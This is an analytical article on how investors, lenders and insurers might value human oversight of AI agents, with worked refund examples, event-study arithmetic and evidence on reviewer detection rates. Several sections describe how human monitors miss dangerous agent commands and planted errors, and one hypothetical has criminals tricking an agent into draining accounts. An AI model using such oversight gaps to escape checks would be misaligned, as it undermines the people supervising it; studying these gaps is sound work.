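# How capital markets price human oversight in businesses run by AI agents

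## What is human oversight in a business run by AI agents, and where would a price for it show?

Human oversight is any arrangement by which a person can approve, watch, correct or stop what an automated system does. It matters to investors because some companies now let software settle insurance claims, approve loans, answer customers, write code and drive cars, with people checking part of the work or none of it. Employing these people is a monthly expense, but the losses they prevent are harder to see. No market quotes a price for oversight, so anyone studying what investors, lenders and insurers think it is worth has to infer it from other prices.

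### One refund, four arrangements

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending a payment or changing software, as well as producing text. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* excludes simple chatbots and defines an agent as a system that manages the steps of a task itself, uses outside software to carry them out, and recognises when the task is complete. Refund approval is one of the guide's typical cases. An agent-operated business is a company, or a line of business within one, in which AI agents or similar automated systems make and carry out routine decisions. Examples include a robotaxi fleet and an automated lender.

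Suppose a customer asks an online shop for a $180 refund because a coffee grinder arrived broken. The shop's AI agent reads the message, looks up the order, checks the complaint against the returns policy, and decides to pay. It then sends an instruction to the payment system but mistakenly enters $1,800.

Under prior approval, often called "human in the loop", the agent prepares the refund, but the money moves only after a clerk looks at it and clicks. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, describe the person here as a gate. A clerk who reads the amount will catch the error, but the business pays perhaps a minute of wages on every refund, and every customer has to wait.

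Under live supervision, or "human on the loop", the agent pays unless somebody intervenes. The shop might hold each payment for sixty seconds so that a supervisor, who watches many conversations on one screen, can cancel it. Baum and Laux call this person a switch, someone who can redirect a process that runs without them. One supervisor covers far more refunds than one clerk, but the $1,800 goes out if the supervisor is looking at another conversation.

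Later review begins after the shop has paid the refund. A reviewer who samples one refund in twenty has a 5% chance of seeing a given refund. If the reviewer catches a mistaken one, the shop can ask for the money back and rewrite the agent's instructions, so the review mostly benefits future refunds. The timing of a review matters more than its label. If the shop holds the day's refunds until someone has checked them in the evening, the reviewer can still stop a payment, and Baum and Laux would class that as live supervision with a delay.

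With no review, the shop finds the missing $1,620 when somebody reconciles the accounts, or never. The customer has little reason to write in.

People can also set limits in advance. A $500 cap on automatic refunds would have blocked the $1,800 refund even if nobody was watching. Baum and Laux count such limits as a form of human correction when people keep revising them based on how the system behaves, but they treat a limit that nobody can revisit as ordinary design.

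Real businesses mix these arrangements. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, advises pausing the agent only for high-risk operations, because people asked to approve every action do so without scrutiny, while an agent that never needs approval has no bounds. Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, also asks for human approval at checkpoints such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and for regular audits of whether the approval still works. A mixture is unavoidable for long tasks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval of each action as inherently impossible once an agent plans and acts over many steps.

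The audits matter because a person can be present and catch nothing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews evidence that people who approve prompt after prompt stop paying close attention (approval fatigue), and that people tend to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. If the clerk sees only "refund for broken grinder, approve?", the wrong amount also passes. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes the general point that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) argues that a gate people pass as a matter of routine provides no oversight at all.

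Later review can also fail. Faas and colleagues followed eight university tutors who spent three months reading the logs of an AI learning assistant and writing corrections. The lecturer used those corrections to update the assistant only once, and the tutors doubted throughout whether their work had any effect. Eight tutors on one course cannot tell us much about a bank, but there too, later review protects the company only to the extent that somebody acts on what the reviewers find.

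The automation rate is the share of cases a system completes with no human involvement, and the detection rate is the share of the system's errors that a human reviewer catches. A company can lower its automation rate by hiring clerks who approve everything, but its losses from errors will not change. To value oversight, an investor would need the detection rate, the system's error rate, and the cost of an error.

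### Operating checks and board oversight

The checks described so far are operating checks, which let someone see or stop a particular action. Investors who talk about "AI oversight" often mean whether a company's board of directors supervises its policy on AI. *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (Wenger, 2026) reports that 65% of the US investors surveyed by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, wanted every company to disclose how its board oversees AI. In their 2025 filings, 54% of the S&P 100, a group of very large US companies, disclosed such oversight. Sodali's *Investor Expectations and Company Disclosures on Governance of AI* (2026) found that 26 of 65 major investment managers had published explicit expectations for AI governance. They asked for directors with relevant skills, a formal policy, attention to AI in strategy and risk management, and disclosure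 that connects these, none of which is an operating check.

Board oversight and human review of individual transactions are connected, since a board can order management to have clerks review large refunds. But a board committee may review the company's AI policy every quarter while an agent pays out an $1,800 refund that no person has checked. A statement about the committee's work is therefore weak evidence that clerks review refunds, and a survey showing that investors want "oversight" doesn't establish whether they would pay for that review.

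### Where a price could show

A company's share price reflects its human oversight together with its products, debts and managers, so it doesn't show the value of oversight separately. The accounts don't help much, because reviewers' wages are usually included in a larger line of costs, and a refund that a reviewer corrected in time leaves no loss to record. Still, oversight could have a visible effect on several prices.

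A price for human oversight would show most directly in profit margins and valuation multiples. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of delivering the product, and a valuation multiple is a company's value divided by its yearly revenue or profit. Suppose a company has $100 million of revenue and $30 million of direct costs, including $5 million for human reviewers. Its gross margin is 70%, and without the reviewers it would be 75%. If investors keep valuing the company at 20 times its profit, dismissing the reviewers adds $100 million to its value, ignoring tax and severance. The gain is smaller if investors expect more losses or apply a lower multiple because the remaining profit looks less safe.

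Share prices also move on news, for instance when a company announces that it is removing human checks or when an unchecked system causes harm.

A lender collects the same interest however much the company saves on wages, but loses money if the company fails. Lenders therefore have more reason than shareholders to worry about a tail loss, a rare loss large enough to threaten the company, and borrowing costs reflect that concern.

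Insurance premiums come closest to a directly quoted price for human oversight. If an insurer offered the same company one premium with human approval of large payments and another without it, the difference would be that insurer's price for the approval. An insurer can also refuse the risk, for example through an AI exclusion, a clause that removes losses involving AI from the policy. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, the actuary James Li describes an agent that misreads a shared inbox and sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong claimant. Li regards the legal position as clear, because the law attributes an agent's acts to its owner. How to price the exposure is unsettled because agents leave limited records of what they did and do not always behave the same way in the same situation.

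### Reading a share price: the event study

Share prices move every day for reasons that have nothing to do with any one announcement. The event study is the standard method for separating the effect of a piece of news from the movement of the market. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, sets out the usual version. It rests on the assumption that investors are rational enough for prices to reflect news at once. The calculation uses two formulas:

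AR = R − (α + βRm)

CAR = the sum of AR over the event window

R is the share's return on a given day, which is its percentage change in price plus any dividend. Rm is the return of the whole market on the same day, usually measured by a broad index such as the S&P 500. β (beta) is the percentage the share tends to move when the market moves 1%, and α (alpha) is the share's average return on a day when the market's return is zero. The researcher estimates α and β from a period of earlier trading, such as the 120 days before the event, and leaves out the event so that it cannot distort the estimate. AR, the abnormal return, is the part of the share's return that the market's movement does not explain. The event window is the days in which the researcher looks for an effect, and CAR, the cumulative abnormal return, is the sum of the abnormal returns on those days.

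A hypothetical company worth $10 billion announces that humans will no longer approve its loans. Its α is 0.02% and its β is 1.2.

| | Share's return (R) | Market's return (Rm) | Expected return (α + βRm) | Abnormal return (AR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day of the news | −3.00% | −0.50% | −0.58% | −2.42% |
| Next day | +0.40% | +1.00% | +1.22% | −0.82% |
| Two-day total (CAR) | | | | −3.24% |

The share rose the next day, but by less than expected for a share of this kind, so the day still counts as a loss. Over the two days, the total loss comes to about $324 million of the company's value.

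That figure may be noise, even though it looks like a price for human approval. If the company's abnormal return normally has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points a day, chance alone would produce a two-day total at least this large, up or down, about one time in four. Researchers therefore need many cases. MacKinlay calculates that, with the same daily variation and a one-day window, a standard test on a single company detects a true effect of 2% only 17% of the time. With twenty companies, the test detects a 2% effect 99% of the time, but a 1% effect only 61% of the time.

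No formula can separate the effect of an announcement from the effect of other news on the same day. If the lender also reports poor quarterly profits that morning, the −3.24% reflects both announcements.

An event study can also miss a real effect if investors expected the event. If they already thought the company was 80% likely to drop human approval, most of the effect was in the price before the announcement, and the study picks up only the remaining fifth. MacKinlay gives new regulation as the typical example of this failure, because politicians debate it in public for months and prices adjust gradually.

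The choice of event date can change the result of an event study. Ekkayokkaya et al. (2023), in *Event study methods in corporate governance studies*, define the event date as the day the market first learns the news, and advise keeping the window as short as possible. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, studied eight companies that earn money from old software systems, around news in February 2026 that AI agents could modernise such systems. Counting from the day before the chosen date to the day after it, their shares lost an average of 6.39% relative to a group of software companies. Counting from the chosen date itself, they lost 0.92%. Almost all of the fall came the day before the chosen date, when CNBC was already covering the story. All eight companies were exposed to the same news on the same days, so they provide much less evidence than eight independent cases would.

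### Two hypotheses

Investors might see human reviewers as a temporary expense that better software will eliminate. Or they might see reviewers as a risk control, worth paying for when the losses they prevent exceed the cost of their wages and the delays they cause. The two views lead to different expectations about each kind of evidence.

| Evidence | Reviewers as a cost to eliminate | Reviewers as a risk control |
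|---|---|---|
| Margins and multiples | Investors pay more for companies with fewer reviewers and give no credit for safer profits | Investors accept a lower margin and pay a higher multiple of profit where checks work |
| Share price when a company removes checks | Positive abnormal return | Negative abnormal return, unless the system has proved that it no longer needs the checks |
| Share price after an automated system causes harm | A fall close to the direct cost, whether or not people were checking | A larger fall where nobody was checking, and falls at similar companies |
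| Borrowing costs | Lenders charge less after the cut, because cash flow improves | Lenders charge more where an unchecked error could sink the company |
| Insurance | Insurers offer the same terms with or without reviewers | Insurers charge less or cover more where people approve risky actions, and refuse some companies that lack such checks |
| Disclosure and investors' questions | Companies advertise automation rates, and investors ask about savings | Companies report detection rates, and investors ask who can stop the system |

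Some of these results would be hard to interpret. If a robotaxi company's share price rises when it takes the safety driver out of its cars, that fits the cost view, but it also fits the risk-control view if investors read the removal as proof that the cars have become safe. If the price falls after an accident, investors may be reacting only to the accident. To show that they also value the missing supervisor, a researcher would have to compare companies that had similar accidents with and without one.

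Insurers and shareholders could also reasonably disagree about the value of a check. An insurer pays for insured losses but not for reviewers' wages, so it has good reason to favour checks. Shareholders bear the wages and any uninsured losses, up to the value of their shares. A discount from an insurer is therefore good evidence that a check reduces losses, but not that shareholders want to fund it. The same investor could also sensibly want the clerk to review $2 million loans but not $180 refunds.

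## When is a human reviewer worth the cost to shareholders?

An investor who wants a clerk to check $2 million loans but not $180 refunds is weighing the price of a check against the loss it is likely to prevent. For a single action, the calculation is:

B = e·d·L − c − (1 − e)·f·b

B is the company's net benefit from having a person review one action by its AI agent. The agent is wrong with probability e, the reviewer catches a share d of its errors, and each uncaught error costs L, so a review saves e·d·L on average. The company pays c for every review. The agent is right with probability 1 − e, but the reviewer wrongly rejects a share f of these correct actions, and each wrong rejection costs b in delay, repeated work and annoyed customers.

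Take an online shop whose agent handles 1,000,000 refunds a year, with a clerk approving each one before the money moves.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| e | Error rate of the agent | 1% |
| d | Detection rate of the reviewer | 60% |
| L | Loss per uncaught error | $150 |
| c | Cost of one review | $1.20 |
| f | Share of correct refunds wrongly rejected | 1% |
| b | Cost of each wrong rejection | $10 |

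Each review saves an average of 90 cents in errors (1% × 60% × $150) but costs $1.20 in wages and about 10 cents in wrong rejections. The shop therefore loses 39.9 cents per refund, or about $399,000 a year. If investors value the shop at 15 times earnings, full review lowers its value by about $6 million, ignoring tax.

Fairly small changes reverse the answer. With the other inputs fixed, full review pays if an error costs more than $217, or if a clerk can do the job for less than 80 cents. It also pays if the agent errs on more than 1.44% of refunds, a threshold that comes from setting B to zero:

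e* = (c + f·b) / (d·L + f·b)

### Reviewing only the risky refunds

The same threshold applies to each refund separately, and some refunds are much more likely to be wrong than others. Suppose the shop can rank them by risk, and the riskiest 10% contain 70% of the errors. If the clerks review only those 100,000 refunds, which contain 7,000 errors, they save $630,000. Wages cost $120,000 and wrong rejections cost $9,300, so the shop gains about $501,000 a year. Reviewing the other 900,000 refunds would lose about $900,000, which is why full review loses money overall.

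The ranking can be much less accurate than that. Reviewing the riskiest tenth breaks even when it holds 14.4% of the errors, compared with 10% in a tenth chosen at random. A larger possible loss also justifies review at a lower chance of error. If an uncaught error on a refund would cost $2,000, review pays for itself once the chance of error passes about 0.11%.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) studies how people use AI predictions and reaches a similar policy, in which a company automates the cases where the AI is confident and gives the uncertain ones to people. It finds that, under this policy, showing those people the AI's prediction adds negligible benefit.

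Companies with similarly accurate agents can need different numbers of reviewers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. An investor who compared only the error rates would miss that the first system needs a third more review.

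A risk ranking also misses any kind of error its software cannot recognise. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated US food-benefit payments in which AI flags suspicious cases for officials to check. Even when the AI found every error of the kinds it could detect, checking only the flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions to the target error rate. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised that number to 27. This is a reason for the shop to keep checking a small random sample of low-risk refunds. Checking the sample costs more than it saves in caught errors, but without it nobody would learn that the ranking had stopped working.

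### A loss larger than the company

So far the worst outcome is a wrong refund. Now suppose the shop cannot rank refunds, so it must review all of them or none. It also faces a tail loss: each year there is a 1-in-500 chance that criminals trick the agent into emptying accounts the shop holds for other merchants, at a total cost of $400 million. Reviewing every refund halves that chance.

Review cuts the expected cost of the disaster from $800,000 to $400,000 a year. That saving is barely more than the $399,000 that full review loses on routine refunds, so review about breaks even for society if we count each routine error as a real cost rather than a transfer to the customer.

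If the company is worth only $50 million, the disaster costs shareholders at most $50 million, because limited liability means they can lose their investment but do not have to pay the company's debts. Halving the disaster's probability is therefore worth $50,000 a year to them, which is $349,000 less than the review costs. Merchants, customers and lenders bear the other $350 million of the loss. Shareholders would favour review only if the company were worth more than about $399 million.

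The classic analysis is Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A party is "judgment proof" if it cannot pay in full what a court orders it to pay. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 treats a possible $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one. In the model, x is the amount spent on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises, and ℓ is the harm. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)·ℓ. An owner who is indifferent to risk, has assets y smaller than ℓ, and must pay for any harm caused will minimise x + p(x)·y instead. Because the owner can lose only y, they spend less on care than is best for society, and nothing if y is small enough. For the same reason, such owners are too willing to start dangerous activities. Shavell's example is a utility with $100 million of assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in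 losses.

In Shavell's model, the problem shrinks if the law holds companies liable only when they were negligent. A shop that reviews every refund would then owe nothing after a disaster, so review would remove the owners' whole expected loss instead of half of it. In the example, they would favour review once the company was worth about $200 million. But Shavell treats care as effort, and reviewers cost money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later reply, finds the opposite ranking when care is a cash expense. Companies then take more care under strict liability, which makes them pay for harm regardless of fault. The refund example cannot show which rule leads to more care, because the shop can buy only one level of it.

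Reputation gives owners a reason to prevent harm even where no court would make them pay for it. If customers leave after a wrong refund, L rises, and once it exceeds $217, full review is worth its cost even if the calculation leaves out the disaster. Reputation adds less reason to prevent the disaster itself, because a company's market value already includes the future sales that its good name will bring. The owners of the $50 million company therefore still have only $50 million to lose.

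Regulators can require human review whether or not it pays. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act makes effective human oversight a primary safeguard, which includes reviewers being able to notice anomalies and override the system. They object that such frameworks give little indication of whether a person can realistically do this for every decision.

Lawmakers could instead make the company insure the full $400 million. The company would be unlikely to buy this insurance voluntarily, because at a fair price it would pay $800,000 a year to spare its owners an expected loss of $100,000. If the law requires the policy and the insurer can see whether clerks review the refunds, the premium falls by $400,000 when they do, which gives the owners the same incentive as society to have refunds reviewed. If the insurer cannot see this, the owners save nothing on the premium by having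 clerks review refunds. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that asset and insurance requirements can both keep some companies with few assets out of worthwhile activities.

Review is worth more to a pension fund that owns shares across the whole stock market, because the fund also owns part of some of the merchants that the disaster would ruin. Suppose 40% of the $350 million would fall on companies in its portfolio, and the fund owns the same percentage of each as it does of the shop. Review would then save the fund and investors like it $190,000 a year instead of $50,000, reducing their net loss from $349,000 to $209,000. They still wouldn't bear the harm to private individuals through their portfolios. The fund would also have to persuade managers, whose pay usually depends on their own company's results, to spend money for the benefit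 of other companies.

### How many errors do reviewers catch?

The example assumed a detection rate of 60%. Most recent measurements are lower, and some of the lowest come from reviewers handling a high volume of routine requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test by the AI developer Anthropic in which 1,053 paid testers worked with its coding agent. The agent asked for permission before running commands, and partway through each session a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the ordinary requests. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests.

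The testers had no project of their own at risk, which probably made them less careful than someone guarding a live system. Anthropic also had a product to promote, an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. But its figures from ordinary use are consistent with the test results. Users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they do object when they have something substantial to judge.

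If the detection rate were 13.6%, the shop's gain from reviewing its riskiest refunds would fall from $501,000 to about $13,500. At 5%, the shop would lose about $77,000.

A company that removes its clerks may replace them with software, so shareholders need to know how much a human reviewer adds to an automated check. In Anthropic's counts, the software let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers had refused 6 of those 116. If people reviewing what the software let through behaved the same way as the testers, they would have caught roughly 5% of the dangerous commands it missed.

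Reviewers who study the work closely do better. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes produced code with a hidden defect. The code passed the visible tests, but the instructions warned that those tests covered only basic functions. The programmers found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks (39%). Self-rated beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

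The programmers in the study spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. A company therefore cannot choose c and d separately. If it presses reviewers to work faster, it should expect them to catch less. It also cannot rely on reviewers to report that they are catching less, because the programmers rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the misses.

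*EduPanel* (2026) also measured wrong rejections. Experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of correct ratings. If the shop's clerks raised false alarms at that rate, wrong rejections under full review would cost the shop $990,000 a year instead of $99,000. The experts caught 55% of the largest errors and 29% of the smallest, which is encouraging for businesses where large errors cost the most. But they rarely revised their own ratings after noticing a problem, and a company still loses L when a reviewer notices an error without correcting it.

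A better display does not necessarily raise the detection rate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a redesigned screen for checking a web-browsing agent. Twelve participants found errors faster with the new version, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

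Field data are scarce. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most empirical research on oversight uses artificial checking tasks. One exception is *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), which recorded the errors of a human and several AI agents running real X-ray experiments together. In three experiments the human detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the specialist agents' errors. Those rates understate the human's contribution because the agents were also checking each other's code and logs. For example, the human noticed that the measurements had shifted away from one material structure and towards another, which led the agents to find a bias in how they were collecting data.

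Inattention explains only part of the low rates. Automation bias, or trusting a machine too readily, can lead people into mistakes they would not have made alone. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment in which participants classified images of cells. On images where the AI's advice was wrong, people made errors 4% of the time without AI and 35% of the time with it, or 32% if the researchers had warned them that the AI could be wrong. A shop that tested its clerks without showing them the agent's recommendation could therefore badly overestimate d.

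Doctors show the same bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training. They could consult ChatGPT's suggestions on six fictional patients, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The group that received sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for the group whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The trial measures the harm from bad advice, so it gives no direct figure for d.

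Expertise reduces automation bias but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an earlier study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that 3.9% of US military cadets showed automation bias in an identification task, compared with 9.0% of the general public.

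Human review can also work well. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that clinicians' editing cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, five of six physicians removed the one invented procedure that auditors found in the AI's drafts. In both cases professionals were checking a document about a patient, and errors in the speech-recognition notes were so common that nobody could have expected a clean draft.

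People also miss many errors in other people's work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes trials in which scientific peer reviewers looked for major errors planted in a manuscript. They found about a third of ten errors in one trial and an average of 2.6 out of nine in another. A detection rate of 60% is therefore optimistic for difficult material, although checking a refund amount against an order is much easier than refereeing a paper.

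### When the agent improves

A better agent makes each review less valuable because there are fewer errors to catch. If nothing else changes, a tenfold fall in e reduces the saving e·d·L tenfold. But d tends to fall too, which reduces the saving further.

People who search for something rare miss it more often when it does appear, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which the miss rate rose from 10% to 30–40% only because targets had become rarer. People can still tell a target from its surroundings about as well as before, but they demand more evidence before they report one. Professional radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too. These are visual searches, so the numbers may not apply to clerks reading refund requests.

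Suppose a better agent cuts the error rate among the shop's riskiest refunds from 7% to 0.7%, and the share of errors that clerks catch falls from 60% to 40%. The saving per review falls from $6.30 to $0.42, so reviews that used to be profitable now cost more than they save.

The company could try paying reviewers to stay vigilant, but Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, in research summarised by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, argue that the pay needed rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox and suggest that some managers will rationally drop oversight or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people alert. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the final output, the cost of sustaining any human effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches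 zero.

In the refund example, suppose a careful check takes effort the clerk values at 50 cents and raises the clerk's detection rate from zero to 60%. With an error rate of 1%, checking changes the outcome of only 0.6% of refunds. A bonus for each correct refund would have to be about $83 to make the effort worthwhile, and the shop would pay it on nearly every refund, including those where the clerk did nothing. At an error rate of 0.1%, the bonus would have to be $833.

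Bonuses for human reviewers cost less when they are more selective. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that people accept AI recommendations by default when nobody rewards them for checking. It also found that results improved when bonuses targeted the cases where human judgment adds the most, though the bonuses also increased mental effort and participants completed fewer tasks.

Some of the decline in checking is sensible. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who decides how long to check each AI draft, where longer checks are more likely to find a defect. In one example, a defect takes five minutes on average to find, ten minutes to fix, and 600 minutes to deal with later if missed. Checking then saves time only if more than about 0.85% of drafts are defective. Above that level, a worker who knows the true error rate checks less as the AI improves, so the work gets faster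 but the share of defects that slip through stays the same.

People may stop checking an AI's work too early if they overestimate its ability. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses how workers' mistaken beliefs about an AI's ability affect their effort, and therefore whether a more capable system improves the combined result. In Lijo's example, a worker who thinks the AI is ten times more reliable than it is appears to save about 12 minutes per draft, but loses 33.5 minutes once someone has to deal with the extra defects.

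The company would need 352 audited drafts in a row without a defect to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%. The same calculation for the shop's 1.44% threshold gives about 206 refunds, checked by somebody who misses nothing. Neither audit would give useful information about a disaster with a 1-in-500 annual chance.

Planted errors can keep reviewers alert. Airport security systems project images of fake weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students search for a letter that appeared in 10% of displays. When the researchers added 50 displays with known targets to 250 real ones, the students found more of the real targets, with hardly any false alarms. The benefit mostly disappeared for targets that did not resemble the planted ones, so fake $1,800 refunds would not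 prepare a clerk for a new kind of fraud.

The shop could plant errors at the same rate, one for every five real refunds. This would add about $24,000 a year in wages to its selective review and would pay for itself if it raised the detection rate by 2.3 percentage points. The shop would also learn its detection rate, at least for errors like the planted ones.

### The accounting asymmetry

In a year of selective review, the shop's accounts show $120,000 in clerks' wages but not the $630,000 in losses that the clerks prevented. If a manager dismisses the clerks, the lower wage bill appears in the next quarterly results. The extra losses appear gradually, as part of a refund total that also changes with sales and product quality. Lenders are a partial exception because they must set money aside for expected loan losses under accounting rules, and better checks can reduce that amount.

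Lijo describes the same problem with measuring working time. One analyst spends 34 minutes checking an AI draft and corrects two wrong figures, while another approves a similar draft in six minutes. Judged by time alone, the second analyst looks better, but whoever later finds the errors left in that draft has to deal with them.

The asymmetry is greatest for rare losses. If the shop reviews no refunds, it has a 98% chance of getting through ten years without the $400 million disaster. In each of those years, it reports about $399,000 more profit than an identical shop that reviews every refund.

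## How do analysts and investors count reviewers when they value a company?

An investor comparing those two shops would probably notice the clerks first in the gross margin. Companies usually record reviewers' wages as a direct cost, so each reviewer lowers that margin. Many young software companies have little or no profit, so investors value them at a multiple of revenue. They usually pay a lower multiple when the gross margin is lower, because less of the revenue can become profit.

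Alder and Birch are invented companies that sell the same service, an AI agent that checks and pays other businesses' invoices. Alder employs 20 human reviewers and Birch employs 100, at a cost of $100,000 per reviewer.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $50 million | $50 million |
| Computing costs | $12.5 million | $12.5 million |
| Reviewers' wages | $2 million | $10 million |
| Gross profit | $35.5 million | $27.5 million |
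| Gross margin | 71% | 55% |
| Assumed multiple of revenue | 8 | 5 |
| Value | $400 million | $250 million |

Birch spends $8 million a year more on reviewers than Alder and is worth $150 million less. Birch's lower gross profit accounts for about $90 million of that gap. Investors pay 11.3 times gross profit for Alder, and at the same multiple Birch would be worth $310 million. The other $60 million of the gap exists because investors value each dollar of Birch's gross profit less than Alder's, perhaps because Birch must hire more reviewers whenever it wins more customers. Investors who saw the reviewers as a risk control would value each dollar of Birch's gross profit more than Alder's. They would have to pay 14.5 times Birch's gross profit for the two companies to be worth the same.

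The benefit of the reviewers may not appear in gross margin. Suppose uncaught errors cost Alder $12 million a year in compensation and legal settlements, and cost Birch $3 million. If both companies record these losses as general expenses, Alder's gross margin stays at 71% and Birch's at 55%, but Birch has $24.5 million left after the losses and Alder has $23.5 million. An analyst who values the companies on final profit would prefer Birch, while one who uses revenue and gross margin would prefer Alder.

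### Why investors compare AI companies with service firms

Casado and Bornstein, writing for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups, argued in *The New Business of AI (and How It's Different From Traditional Software)* (2020) that human labour makes AI companies look like service firms. They put gross margins at 60–80% or more for software companies, often 50–60% for AI companies, and 30–50% for service firms. The AI figure came from interviews with several founders, so it is only a rough guide.

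Computing often took 25% or more of an AI company's revenue, and people were the other large cost. Many companies spent up to 10–15% of revenue on preparing training data, and some also needed people to work alongside the system in real time, such as content moderators or remote operators of self-driving vehicles. Casado and Bornstein advised founders to measure these costs and not let them "hide in R&D". A company that records its reviewers as research staff, perhaps because their corrections also train the model, reports a higher gross margin but the same profit.

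They expected companies to need fewer people as models improved, but doubted that anyone would remove humans entirely. Some problems were too hard for the AI of the time, and safety, fairness and trust required "meaningful human oversight". They also doubted that full automation would raise margins much. Somebody or something has to process every case, so a company that cuts its spending on people tends to spend more on computing.

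Recent estimates in *Unlocking agentic value*, from the consulting firm EY, fit that last point. One customer-service exchange cost an estimated $0.04 in 2023, when a simple chatbot answered it, and $1.20 in 2026, when an agent plans the work and calls on other software. The 2026 figure equals the cost of one human review in the refund example. The agent does far more than the chatbot, so the comparison doesn't show that the same work has become more expensive.

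Casado and Bornstein treated human support as a lasting cost and told founders to plan for lower margins. They didn't suggest that a company with good oversight deserved a higher price. a16z's *The Economic Case for Generative AI and Foundation Models* more bluntly describes people in the loop as often "a burdensome cost that weighs on gross margins", although it says they keep the system accurate.

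In *Questioning Margins Is a Boring Cliche*, a16z has since argued that investors worry too much about margins. It points out that critics also complained about margins at Amazon and Netflix, and that a low gross margin at one moment is a poor guide to a company's future. A start-up can limit its heaviest users or send easy requests to cheaper models. The price of running a model of a given quality had also fallen by a factor of between 10 and more than 100 in 18 months, depending on the test. a16z recommends looking at whether customers stay and spend more.

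This defence works much better for computing bills than for reviewers' wages. Investors can accept a start-up's computing costs if they expect the price of computing to keep falling, but wages do not fall tenfold in 18 months. They can accept the cost of reviewers only if they expect the company to need fewer of them per customer or to charge more because of them. a16z also accepts that investors should value a business lower if its margins are "systemically low", and they would see a company with a permanent review team that way. The firm invests in AI companies, so it benefits when they are valued highly.

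Reviewers also matter to arguments about market size. a16z's *AI Turns Capital to Labor* suggests that software companies which now charge for each user could charge instead for "quasi humans" that replace or assist staff. a16z's *AI Will Supercharge Modelbusters* identifies the opportunity as a $6 trillion market for white-collar services, 20 times what US companies spend on business software. On this view, sellers of AI agents compete for the money their customers spend on wages. If a customer spends $1 million a year on processing invoices and would still have to spend $300,000 on reviewers, it will pay at most $700,000 for the agent. So reviewers can limit the seller's revenue even when the customer employs them and they don't affect the seller's gross margin.

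### Revenue per employee

Some investors also divide revenue or gross profit by the number of employees. If Alder and Birch each have 130 other staff, Alder's revenue per employee is $333,000 and Birch's is $217,000. Birch could match Alder by moving 80 reviewers to an outside contractor at the same cost. The same people would check the same invoices, and the gross margin would stay at 55%. Revenue per employee is therefore weak evidence about oversight, even setting aside the few companies that have hidden human workers from investors.

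Other changes can also affect revenue per employee. Lemonade is a US insurer that uses AI to sell policies and handle claims. On its earnings call for the second quarter of 2026, Lemonade (2026) reported revenue of $294 million and 1,339 employees, or about $220,000 per employee for the quarter. Revenue per employee was roughly 70% higher than a year earlier, but the yearly value of its policies per employee rose only about 26%. Most of the difference came from reinsurance, the insurance that insurers buy for themselves. Lemonade now passes less of its premium on to reinsurers, so more of it counts as revenue. An investor who attributed the whole 70% to automation would greatly overestimate automation's effect.

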